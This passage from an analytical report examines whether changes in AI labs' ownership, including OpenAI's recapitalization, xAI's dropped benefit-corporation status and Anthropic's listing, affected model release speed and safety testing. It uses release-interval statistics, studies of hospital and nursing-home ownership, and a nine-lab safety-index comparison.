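Investors gained more. The deal removed the caps on their returns and old restrictions on raising capital. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

### A controller with a stake in the profits

The change in the Foundation's incentives may matter more than the change in investors' incentives. Previously, the nonprofit received money from the company only after investors had reached their caps. It now holds 26% of the ordinary stock and gains whenever OpenAI's value rises. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the stock at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. A 1% rise in OpenAI's value was therefore worth about $1.4 billion to the Foundation, or 34 times the $41 million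 it gave in grants that year.

OpenAI presents this as an advantage. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have for charity. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes this as a long-term incentive, and the long wait does discourage sacrificing the company's future for a quick launch. But the warrant also gives the Foundation a mild reason to take risks, because it pays only if the share price grows that much and the Foundation loses nothing on it if the company fails.

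Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who teach law and business at Berkeley and Copenhagen, think the recapitalization pushed OpenAI toward profit even though control did not change. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they compare OpenAI to Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, whose owners are foundations. The company competes like any other business, and the foundation gives away its share of the profits. The foundation can then justify a contract that looks bad for the mission by pointing to the charity it funds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust supervises the company but takes none of its profits, so its trustees can't use that argument.

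This is the best version of the profit account for OpenAI, because it explains how a change in profit claims could affect a lab whose controller stays the same. It is still mostly theory, since Eldar and Ørberg's example is a dispute over military contracts rather than a shortened test. The Foundation's directors also don't personally receive its gains, and the rule on safety decisions, if they obey it, bars them from using the argument where it would do the most damage.

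A table of who owns OpenAI's stock doesn't include its directors' other financial interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the company, Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the recapitalization.

### Has the Foundation used its powers?

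When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

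The committee can therefore slow a launch, and has done so. But the reported testimony omits when the delays happened, the most important detail for a before-and-after comparison. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, more than a year before the recapitalization. If both formal requests came before the recapitalization, they show how OpenAI behaved under the caps. If both came afterward, they are modest evidence that removing the caps didn't stop the nonprofit from acting. It would also help to know whether the delays lasted days or months.

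The committee may be too small for its job. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. That month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at CAISI, to its board and to the committee. Because he is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board, his appointment met the requirement for a second independent Foundation director, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards.

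Not For Private Gain describes one possible sign that OpenAI loosened its safety commitments after the recapitalization. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Unlike the older Preparedness Framework, it does not promise to stop development at the Critical level, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outsiders' input on its tests. Legal risk is a simpler explanation for this wording than a retreat on safety. OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the new document's promises, so almost any company's lawyers would keep those promises to a minimum. The older framework also remained in force, and OpenAI paused training twice later that year.

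### xAI lost a label

xAI's change in 2024 is close to a pure test of benefit-corporation status, because so little else about its ownership changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023. In April it became a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. As late as May 2025, xAI still told a court that it was a benefit corporation.

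If the status had restrained xAI, its releases should have sped up once the status was gone, but ARK's median for xAI rose from 105 days in 2024 to 135.5 in 2025. Those figures are too unreliable to prove that xAI slowed down, but they don't show that it sped up. There is also no published testing window from before May 2024 to compare with later ones.

The long silence about xAI's change is more informative than the intervals. A legal purpose could restrain a company if its directors take it seriously, or if outsiders use it to hold the company to account. Few outsiders knew about the change, so few could react to it, and xAI's own lawyers apparently went on as if nothing had happened. Since xAI's court filings didn't reflect the loss of the label for a year, the label probably wasn't affecting its launch dates.

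xAI's move into SpaceX in February 2026 was a larger change on paper. Its former owners' interests became part of a rocket and satellite business, and the public could buy shares from June. But Musk was in charge of xAI before the merger and controls SpaceX's votes after it. The merger could still affect racing through money, since xAI can now draw on SpaceX's funds and has to compete with rockets for them. That would be an effect of funding, with no change in who makes the decisions.

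### Anthropic's listing gave the founders more votes

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It published the filing on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. Zinner reports that suppliers bought shares at the same time, including about $10 billion worth by Google and $1 billion by the chip company Broadcom.

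By Lichtenberg's count, there are now five classes of common stock. The public can buy only one of them, which carries one vote per share. The co-founders' special share is in another class, Class F, and they hold it through a company of which all seven are members. They keep their 50.1% of the vote however many ordinary shares other people buy (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

Control therefore did change a little. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted the extra votes to protect its founders from outside shareholders. The extra votes may also protect the Trust. Anthropic's rules have long let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's powers. If the founders' share counts in such a vote, outside investors hold at most 49.9% and can't reach even a simple majority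 without the founders. But the founders would also need far fewer allies to change the Trust's powers than they would without that share.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about the company as a whole, arguing that its structure could shield long-term research from investors who want quick returns but concentrates power in a small group. If profit drives racing, the listing should cause less of it than an ordinary one, because the new shareholders can complain but can't replace the board. They would have to influence Anthropic through its share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise money and how much its employees' stock is worth.

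The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make a higher share price matter less to them personally. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, who expects "the real test" to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### A difference-in-differences calculation

OpenAI's recapitalization is the only one of these changes that both made a real change to who profits and has release data from before and after. According to ARK, OpenAI's median interval between major releases fell from 58 days in 2025 to 49 in early 2026. The new structure might have caused that drop, or the drop might have happened anyway because every lab was getting faster.

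Difference-in-differences is a standard method for separating these possibilities. It subtracts the change at a lab that didn't go through the event from the change at the lab that did. If Y is the median interval,

effect = (Y₂₀₂₆ − Y₂₀₂₅ at OpenAI) − (Y₂₀₂₆ − Y₂₀₂₅ at the comparison lab).

With Anthropic as the comparison, the result is −9 − (−3.5) = −5.5 days, meaning that OpenAI's interval shrank by 5.5 days more than Anthropic's. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 2023 to 2024, when OpenAI's median fell by 86 days.

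| Comparison lab | Its change, 2025 to 2026 | Estimated effect on OpenAI | The same estimate for 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −3.5 | −5.5 | −128 |
| xAI | 0 | −9 | No valid figure |
| Google | +25.5 | −34.5 | +19 |
| Meta | +112 | −121 | −313 |

All four estimates for 2026 are negative, which seems to support the profit account, but their size depends on the comparison lab. They range from less than a week with Anthropic as the comparison to four months with Meta, so a researcher could make the recapitalization appear to matter very little or a great deal by choosing between them.

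The method works only if OpenAI and the comparison lab would have had parallel trends: without the recapitalization, both labs' intervals would have changed by the same number of days, even if they started at different lengths. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the change, so researchers usually check whether the two labs' intervals changed by similar amounts in earlier years. OpenAI kept the same ownership form from 2023 to 2024, so the method should estimate an effect of roughly zero for those years. Instead, it gives estimates from −313 to +19 days. The labs' trends were far from parallel, and the errors are larger than the effects the method is supposed to detect.

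ARK's figures for xAI and Meta are weak, and the comparison labs have two other problems. First, xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026, so its ownership also changed during the period. Second, the labs react to each other. If OpenAI speeds up and Google hurries to keep pace, Google's interval shrinks too, and subtracting that change from OpenAI's hides part of the effect.

ARK's periods don't match the event either. The recapitalization took effect on October 28, so the 2025 figure, used as the "before" value, includes about two months of the new structure. If the figures were averages, the comparison would show only five sixths of any real change, and a true effect of −12 days would appear as −10. Medians have no such simple correction. OpenAI's managers had also been planning a restructuring since 2024, and may have started to run it like an uncapped company before it formally became one.

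The 2026 figures end on April 28, and later releases change the result. By the end of November, the median for the year was 56 days at OpenAI and 69.5 at Anthropic, which makes the changes from 2025 −2 and −5.5 days. The estimated effect is then

−2 − (−5.5) = +3.5 days.

With seven more months of data, the estimate changes sign, and OpenAI appears to have slowed down relative to Anthropic. The estimate against Meta is even less stable. Counting Muse Spark 1.1 lowers Meta's 2026 median to about 230 days, which changes the estimate from −121 to roughly +24.

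ARK's sample of five labs would be small even if its data were perfect. OpenAI's fall of 9 days was the largest of the five, but if ownership had no effect and each lab were equally likely to have the largest fall, OpenAI would still have it one time in five. So ARK's data neither show nor rule out that the recapitalization changed how often OpenAI releases models.

### Gemini 3 arrived three weeks later

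Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI reportedly declared a "code red" in early December, and GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. Comparing OpenAI before and after October 2025 therefore also means comparing it before and after its strongest challenge from Google.

Six weeks after lifting the limits on its investors' profits, OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.2 to beat a competitor. The reported emergency in December was a response to Gemini 3, and OpenAI had already hurried the testing of GPT-4o and o3 while the limits were in place, so it would very likely have declared an emergency even if they had remained. It is unclear whether it would have cut testing as much, because there is no reliable figure for GPT-5.2's testing time to compare with GPT-4o's single week.

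Subtracting another lab's trend doesn't remove the effect of Gemini 3, because the launch didn't affect all labs equally. Google launched the model itself. Anthropic faced the same new competitor, but it sells mainly to businesses and programmers, whereas Gemini competes directly with ChatGPT for ordinary users. If Gemini 3 shortened OpenAI's intervals by 4 days more than Anthropic's, the recapitalization could account for only 1.5 of the 5.5 days in the first calculation.

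Measuring more often than once a year would help a little. If OpenAI had sped up in early November, after the recapitalization but before Google's launch, ownership would be the better explanation. GPT-5.1 did come out in that period, on November 12, but a model takes months to build, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before the recapitalization. The 21 days between the two events are too few to show much about the effect of the new ownership.

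### Anthropic has listed and OpenAI hasn't

The same delay makes it far too early to judge the effect of Anthropic's listing. By December 5, 2026, only 16 days had passed since trading began, and Anthropic's latest top model, Fable 5.2, had come out ten days before the listing. At Anthropic's usual pace of about 70 days between top models, the next one would arrive in mid-January 2027, but its development would have begun before the listing. The first interval to fall entirely after the listing would end in late March. Even by the end of 2027, Anthropic would have completed only four or five such intervals, about as many as were used to calculate the unstable medians above.

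The start date is also debatable. Investors could vote their new shares from November 19, but Anthropic had been preparing to sell them since at least June. A company about to sell shares has reason to look fast-growing, and perhaps also to avoid a safety scandal. As late as September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) noted that no public document contained the founders' voting terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the founders began to count on those terms.

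OpenAI is now a natural comparison for Anthropic. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported on June 8 that OpenAI had also filed confidentially, a week after Anthropic's announcement, without deciding when to list. It stayed private for the rest of 2026. The two labs sell similar products, both are mission-bound, and they were at nearly the same stage when Anthropic went ahead and OpenAI waited. If Anthropic's median interval fell from 69.5 days in 2026 to 60 in 2027 while OpenAI's fell from 56 to 54, the estimated effect of listing would be −9.5 − (−2) = −7.5 days.

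That estimate would be biased because the labs chose whether to list or wait. Companies tend to sell shares when business is unusually good. If demand for Claude would have made Anthropic release models 7.5 days faster even without the listing, and OpenAI only 2 days faster, the calculation would give −5.5 days even if the listing had no effect. A lab might also stay private because it plans something shareholders would dislike, such as a long pause or a very expensive training run.

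OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner, and Eldar and Ørberg think this plan already pushes it to concentrate on profit. If so, comparing OpenAI with Anthropic understates the effect of listing pressure, because both labs are under it. The comparison period may also be short. If OpenAI listed in June 2027, Anthropic would by then have completed about two full intervals as a listed company, though OpenAI's own listing would provide another event to study.

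Testing windows would be better to track than release dates, but a later comparison will need figures from before November 2026, and neither lab has published enough of them.

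## What ownership studies of hospitals, nursing homes and listed companies found

The estimates for OpenAI's release intervals changed sign with a few more months of data, partly because there was only one restructured lab to study. Economists who study hospitals, nursing homes and ordinary companies have hundreds or thousands of cases, and many of those organizations have changed owners.

Even so, economists can't just compare averages. A nonprofit hospital that becomes a for-profit company has often been losing money for years. If its care is worse two years later, the new owners may be to blame, or the hospital may have been declining anyway. Economists call this problem selection, and much of the work in a good ownership study goes into dealing with it.

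None of these studies measures racing. They measure speed, quality or investment, so each can inform only part of the question about AI labs.

### For-profit hospitals open and close faster

Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues (2006), in *Does the profit motive make Jack nimble?*, studied how quickly for-profit and nonprofit hospitals entered and left the market, using data on short-term hospitals in 3,070 US counties from 1984 to 2000. New for-profit hospitals opened at a yearly rate of 1.75% of the existing number, compared with 0.26% for nonprofits. For-profits also closed more often, at 2.04% a year compared with 0.73%.

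For-profits responded more strongly than nonprofits to demand, which the researchers measured by growth in the elderly population. They estimated that a typical county with 1% more elderly people in 2000 would have had 3.3% more for-profit openings and 1.1% more nonprofit ones.

Nonprofits were not the first to enter growing markets. This counts against the theory that they stay open where a for-profit would give up because they value treating patients for its own sake, since that motive should also make them enter first. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest that nonprofits lacked the money. Donations to American hospitals, adjusted for inflation, fell from a peak of $2.1 billion in 1965 to $603 million in 1981. OpenAI also lacked money before 2019, but mission-bound labs can now sell shares, so there is less reason to expect them to be slower than other labs.

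For-profit hospitals might also have closed more often because they chose less stable places. To test this, the researchers compared counties that had both kinds of hospital with counties that had only one. The table shows the share of hospitals that closed over the whole period in the quarter of counties where the elderly population grew least.

| Counties | For-profits that closed | Nonprofits that closed | Difference |
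|---|---|---|---|
| With only one of the two kinds | 28% | 20% | 8 points |
| With both kinds | 48% | 18% | 30 points |

The difference was 22 points larger where both kinds of hospital faced the same conditions. It should have nearly disappeared there if local conditions explained all of it. Each of the other three quarters of the sample showed the same pattern, though in one of them the result could easily have been chance.

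The findings on closures are less reliable than those on openings, because they changed when the researchers used areas larger than counties. The economist Mark Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded to financial incentives as much as for-profits did.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospital conversions from nonprofit to for-profit are uncommon, but there are enough to study. The Harvard economist David Cutler and Jill Horwitz counted 330 between 1970 and 1995, among about 5,000 nonprofit hospitals.

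Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha used Medicare records to compare 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar ones that didn't. The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their mortality rates and scores on standard quality measures did not change relative to the others, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve care. Studies of conversions in the 1990s had generally found worse outcomes, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*

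Matching similar hospitals removes only the differences researchers can observe. Cutler noted in the Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016) that the converted hospitals had once been struggling. New money may have improved care while the profit motive worsened it, leaving mortality about the same.

Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, tried to separate the two. Their sample has 5,064 hospitals, of which 509 converted between 1991 and 2019. Some states passed laws that made conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. A hospital in a strict state was therefore less likely to convert, for reasons unrelated to its own finances. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. In its simplest form, the calculation is

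effect of converting = (difference in outcomes between lax and strict states) / (difference in the share of hospitals that convert).

Suppose 12% of hospitals convert in lax states and 4% in strict ones, and emergency visits fall by 0.8% more in the lax states. If the extra conversions caused all of that additional fall, each one reduced a hospital's emergency visits by 0.8% / 0.08 = 10%. This estimate is valid only if the laws affect hospitals solely through conversions. Herpfer and colleagues checked, for instance, that the laws did not change how often for-profit hospitals became nonprofit.

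They found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and performed more profitable surgery, and that patient satisfaction fell. Joynt's team had found no change in the proportion of poor patients, so the two studies partly conflict. The instrument better accounts for hidden differences between hospitals, but neither study shows that conversion made patients more likely to die.

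Ownership seems to have affected hospitals' choice of services more than how well they treated the patients they accepted. If AI labs are similar, a stronger profit motive would first reduce work that earns nothing, such as tests for rare catastrophic risks. The product's everyday reliability would stay the same or improve, so customers might not notice any difference.

In Herpfer and colleagues' study, the services that shrank after conversion were ones that a hospital must provide to keep its federal tax exemption. This suggests that tax law, and not only the hospitals' charters or boards, had kept the nonprofits providing them. No tax exemption depends on how long OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's agreement with the California attorney general, which protects the safety committee's power to halt a release but sets no minimum amount of testing.

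### New owners of for-profit nursing homes

About 70% of American nursing homes are for-profit, so researchers can study what happens when one for-profit owner replaces another. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. Its data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes in 128 deals.

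There were two selection problems. Buyers choose which homes to acquire, so the researchers compared each home with itself before and after the purchase. The mix of patients also changes after a purchase, so they used distance as an instrument, as the state laws were used for hospitals. Patients usually go to a nearby home (the median distance was 4.8 miles), so someone who lives close to a home owned by private equity is more likely to end up there, whatever their health.

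Private equity ownership raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by about 2% in the plain before-and-after comparison, and by 11% with the distance method, which corrects for differences between patients. The plain comparison missed most of the increase because the homes had begun to admit healthier patients.

Incident counts for AI models could mislead in the same way. If a lab gives a dangerous model only to carefully chosen customers, few incidents will occur, but that doesn't show that the model would be safe if anyone could use it. A fair comparison between labs would have to account for who used each model and for what.

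Gupta and colleagues found that nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day after a private equity purchase. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with large debts. The homes were for-profit before and after the purchase, so legal form can't explain the extra deaths. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, stresses that the study separates the effect of private equity from the effect of the profit motive in general.

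This study is the strongest evidence here that control can matter when legal form stays the same. It also helps explain why so little could be learned from the AI labs' reorganizations, which left the same people in charge. But private equity brings new debt as well as new managers, and the study can't fully separate their effects.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully account for how buyers choose homes, and that homes private equity hasn't bought might benefit from a purchase. *Private equity ownership and nursing home quality* (Huang and Bowblis, 2018) used the same distance method in Ohio and found little decline in quality. It covered long-term residents and did not examine mortality, so both findings can be right.

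### Does a stock market listing change investment?

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) compared 2,595 listed American companies with 1,476 private ones of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011. The listed companies invested 3.7% of their assets a year, and the private ones 6.8%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, which the researchers measured by sales growth. When growth rose by ten percentage points, private companies raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, and listed ones by 0.3%.

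They attribute the gap to short-termism. A manager who wants a higher share price now can raise current profits by cutting investments that would pay off later. As evidence, they report that listed and private companies reacted about equally to opportunities in industries where share prices hardly respond to profit announcements.

Companies that choose to list may already differ from those that stay private. The researchers therefore looked at 90 companies that listed only so that existing owners could sell shares, without raising new money. Those companies invested less after listing than before. As a further check, the researchers used the supply of venture capital in a company's home state soon after its founding, because a larger supply made a later listing more likely, and the gap remained.

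Short-termism could make an AI lab race more or less. Safety testing costs money now and mostly prevents later losses, so a manager worried about the next quarter might cut it. But the same manager might also buy less computing power, which would slow the lab down.

But these results may not apply to a company like Anthropic. The largest tenth of listed companies reacted to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did, and Anthropic's listing was the biggest ever. That listing also raised new money, which the 90 companies' listings did not. Asker and colleagues had no figures for private companies' research spending, which matters more at an AI lab than spending on buildings and machines.

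Later studies using other data reached different results from theirs. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues used tax returns in *Investment differences between public and private firms* (2021) and found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical assets, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), also followed companies that changed status and found that they devoted more of their investment to research after listing and less after leaving the stock market.

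In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 natural gas projects. Instead of expanding when expensive new drilling opportunities appeared, private companies sold the projects to listed companies, which could raise money more easily. Asker and colleagues reply that gas producers' share prices react relatively little to profit announcements, so their managers have less reason to think short-term.

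For a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power, the gas industry is probably the closer comparison. It supports the explanation based on access to capital, because listing let companies afford to do more. None of these studies shows whether faster investment reduced safety.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Foundations own many companies in Denmark. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. After adjustment for size, industry and profits, the foundation-owned companies financed 11 percentage points more of their assets with owners' capital instead of debt. Their managers also left less often. But the foundation-owned companies averaged only 0.48 on an index of long-term behavior from 0 to 1, against 0.46 for the others.

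Thomsen and colleagues had no instrumental variable, so they addressed selection by comparing more similar companies. The 11-point difference in owners' capital shrank to 8 points among large companies, and to 6 when they compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones. Foundation-owned companies were also not clearly less likely than family-owned ones to close or be sold. A good part of the apparent foundation effect may therefore come from having any patient owner in firm control, so founder-controlled AI labs could show it too.

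Their most striking result is about survival. Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, and other companies a 10% chance. But founders usually give a foundation a company that already exists, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. If a company has to reach age a before its founder gives it away, its chance of reaching 40 is

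P(40 given a) = P(40) / P(a).

If a third of ordinary companies reach that age, those that do have about a 30% chance (10% / 33%) of reaching 40, even if the foundation contributes nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the way foundations begin explains part of the gap.

A *Corrigendum* (2019) added that nine industrial foundations had helped to fund the project. This is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though it doesn't invalidate the results. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a later review from Copenhagen, finds that foundation-owned companies pay well and dismiss staff less often, but warns that the model depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

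The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect because an industrial foundation's main aim is usually to preserve its company, while the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to put a public mission first. Patience helps a company survive, but an owner who is patient about profits can still allow a rushed release if it mainly endangers outsiders.

### Competition can narrow or widen the differences

Nonprofits that face strong competition may come to behave like for-profits. Herpfer and colleagues found that converting to for-profit status did not improve hospitals' overall profitability, after counting higher taxes and lost public support. They infer that the hospital market is fairly competitive and that this forces nonprofits to pursue profitable services too. A mission-bound lab with close rivals could face the same pressure, as the capital account predicts.

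Not all the evidence fits this pattern. The difference in closures was larger in counties where nonprofit and for-profit hospitals operated side by side. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity ownership improved nurse staffing at nursing homes in competitive markets and worsened it where a few owners dominated.

A likely reason is that a nursing home with local competitors loses residents if it cuts staff too far. But competition protects people only when they can judge quality and go elsewhere. An AI lab's customers can compare models' speed and ability within minutes, but they can't see how many weeks of testing a model had. People who have never used the model may also suffer the worst harms. Competition between labs therefore probably rewards releasing models quickly more than testing them carefully, which would leave mission-bound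 labs under the same pressure as the rest.

### Why researchers can't repeat these studies on AI labs

With only nine labs, researchers can't match dozens of converted labs with similar unconverted ones. No regulator collects quality data on AI models comparable to the data on hospitals and nursing homes. Medicare records show whether each patient died within 90 days of leaving a nursing home, and the government requires hospitals to survey random samples of patients and publishes quality ratings for nursing homes. Deaths in nursing homes are also common enough for researchers to detect an 11% increase, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen or may happen once. Researchers studying labs have to rely on indirect measures such as testing time, and nobody has measured how much harm an extra week of testing prevents.

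A good instrument would be just as hard to find, because it would have to change the ownership of many labs without affecting their safety practices in any other way. The attorneys general of Delaware and California influenced OpenAI's ownership in 2025, much as state officials influenced hospital conversions. But they affected only one lab, and they negotiated safety terms in the same agreement, so any later change in OpenAI's testing could have come from those terms instead of its new ownership.

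## Separating ownership from market position, funding and leadership

Nine labs are too few for the methods hospital researchers use, but an analyst can still compare the labs, calculate how likely a pattern would be to arise by chance, and check whether another factor explains it.

In the table below, "missing" means no figure is public. "None found" means only that no press report turned up, which may reflect less scrutiny. The last column is the overall score in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

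| Lab | Median days between top models, 2026 | Longest outside testing before release | Reports of compressed tests | Compute growth, 2025 | Safety share of staff | Announced restraint, 2026 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69.5 | Under 12 days | None found | 5.7-fold | Missing | Held back Mythos Preview | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 56 | About three weeks | GPT-4o, o3 | 4.5-fold | Missing | Two training pauses | 2.28 |
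| Google DeepMind | 93 (to April) | Two to three weeks | None found | 3.8-fold | Missing | None found | 2.01 |
| Meta | 368 (to April) | Missing | None found | 4.0-fold | Missing | None found | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Missing | 0 days | None found | Missing | Missing (team of "10+") | None found | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Missing | Missing | None found | Missing | Missing | None found | 0.87 |
| xAI | 135.5 (to April, perhaps out of date) | Missing | None found | 3.1-fold | Missing | None found | 0.65 |
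| DeepSeek | Missing | Missing | None found | Missing | Missing | None found | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Missing | Missing | None found | Missing | Missing | None found | 0.33 |

Comparing nine labs on four measures (release intervals, outside testing, compute growth and safety staffing) requires 36 figures, but only 14 are public. Six of the eight figures for the two mission-bound labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public, compared with eight of the 28 for the seven ordinary labs. Google DeepMind is the only ordinary lab with public figures for releases, testing and compute, so it is the only one that can be compared with OpenAI and Anthropic on all three.

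### Could the rankings be chance?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two mission-bound labs, have the two highest index scores. An exact permutation test gives the probability of this happening by chance. There are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 ways to assign the label "mission-bound" to two of the nine labs, and only one gives it to the two highest scorers. If ownership had nothing to do with the scores, this pattern would therefore appear 1 time in 36, or 2.8% of the time.

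The two mission-bound labs also had the shortest median intervals between releases of the five American labs in ARK's figures for early 2026. There are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 ways to pick two labs from five, so chance alone would put these two labs in the top two 1 time in 10. With only five labs, no ranking could give a lower probability, however large the gaps between them.

The result for speed is weaker than 1 in 10 suggests, because 2026 is the only one of ARK's four years in which these two labs were the fastest pair. If each year were a separate draw, the chance of seeing the pattern at least once in four years would be

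1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

Picking the most striking year exaggerates the evidence, even though the years aren't fully independent because a fast lab tends to stay fast. Google's position could also change with a full year of data. SwiftAlerts reported that Google sped up in the second quarter of 2026, while Segreto, counting different models, found that Google's average gap had widened.

So the same two labs look safest on one measure and fastest on another. If speed came at the cost of safety, the two rankings should run in opposite directions. Among the five American labs they run almost in parallel. Ranked by index score, the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. Ranked by speed, it is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. If d is the difference between a lab's two ranks, the usual rank correlation for n labs is

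1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8,

where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Probably some third factor, such as money or talent, helps a lab both to ship often and to run a respectable safety program. It may also be that the index doesn't measure racing at all.

### What the index scores contain

The Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers each graded the domains they knew best, from A to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

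One of the 37 indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers whether a company's legal setup contains "enforceable commitments that prioritize safety over profit incentives". A mission-bound lab can therefore gain credit for its ownership form even if that form never changes a decision. Using the total score to show that ownership makes labs safer is partly circular, because the score already includes ownership.

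The size of this problem can be estimated. Structure is one of four indicators in the governance domain, and the other three concern whistleblowing. The published figures don't allow anyone to remove structure alone, but removing the whole domain is easy. If S is the overall score and V the governance score, the average of the other five domains is

(6 × S − V) / 5.

The Institute publishes only letter grades for single domains. It evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's score of 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−, earned a C+. Each letter therefore gives a narrow range for V.

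| Lab | Published score | Governance grade | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 2.53–2.59 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 2.01–2.07 |

With this correction, the order stays the same and the ranges don't overlap, so the circularity, though real, doesn't produce the ranking. But the correction can't account for a halo effect. Reviewers who admired Anthropic's Trust may also have judged its safety framework more generously.

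Disclosure is a bigger problem. The five labs that answered the Institute's survey have the five highest scores, which among nine labs would happen by chance 1 time in 126. Answering the survey separates high scorers from low scorers better than ownership does, although the lowest-scoring respondent, Z.ai, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. The link is also partly circular, because taking part in the survey is another of the 37 indicators and the answers fill gaps in several more. The Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety practice.

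Two of the index's more easily counted measures do not consider ownership. The first is a list of published research on extreme risks from AI, which Zach Stein-Perlman began for the site AI Lab Watch and the Institute extended to May 2026. It has 46 entries for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other labs. The second rates whistleblowing policies on 29 points, and the average scores out of 10 are 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta. On both measures, Google ranks between Anthropic and OpenAI, the two mission-bound labs. A random ranking would place both mission-bound labs in the top three 1 time in 12 (3 of 36 possible pairs of ranks), so their high placement on either measure is weak evidence that ownership matters.

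### A lab's lead and its stake in winning

Market position is the most obvious rival explanation. A lab with a comfortable lead can afford to test for another month, whoever owns it.

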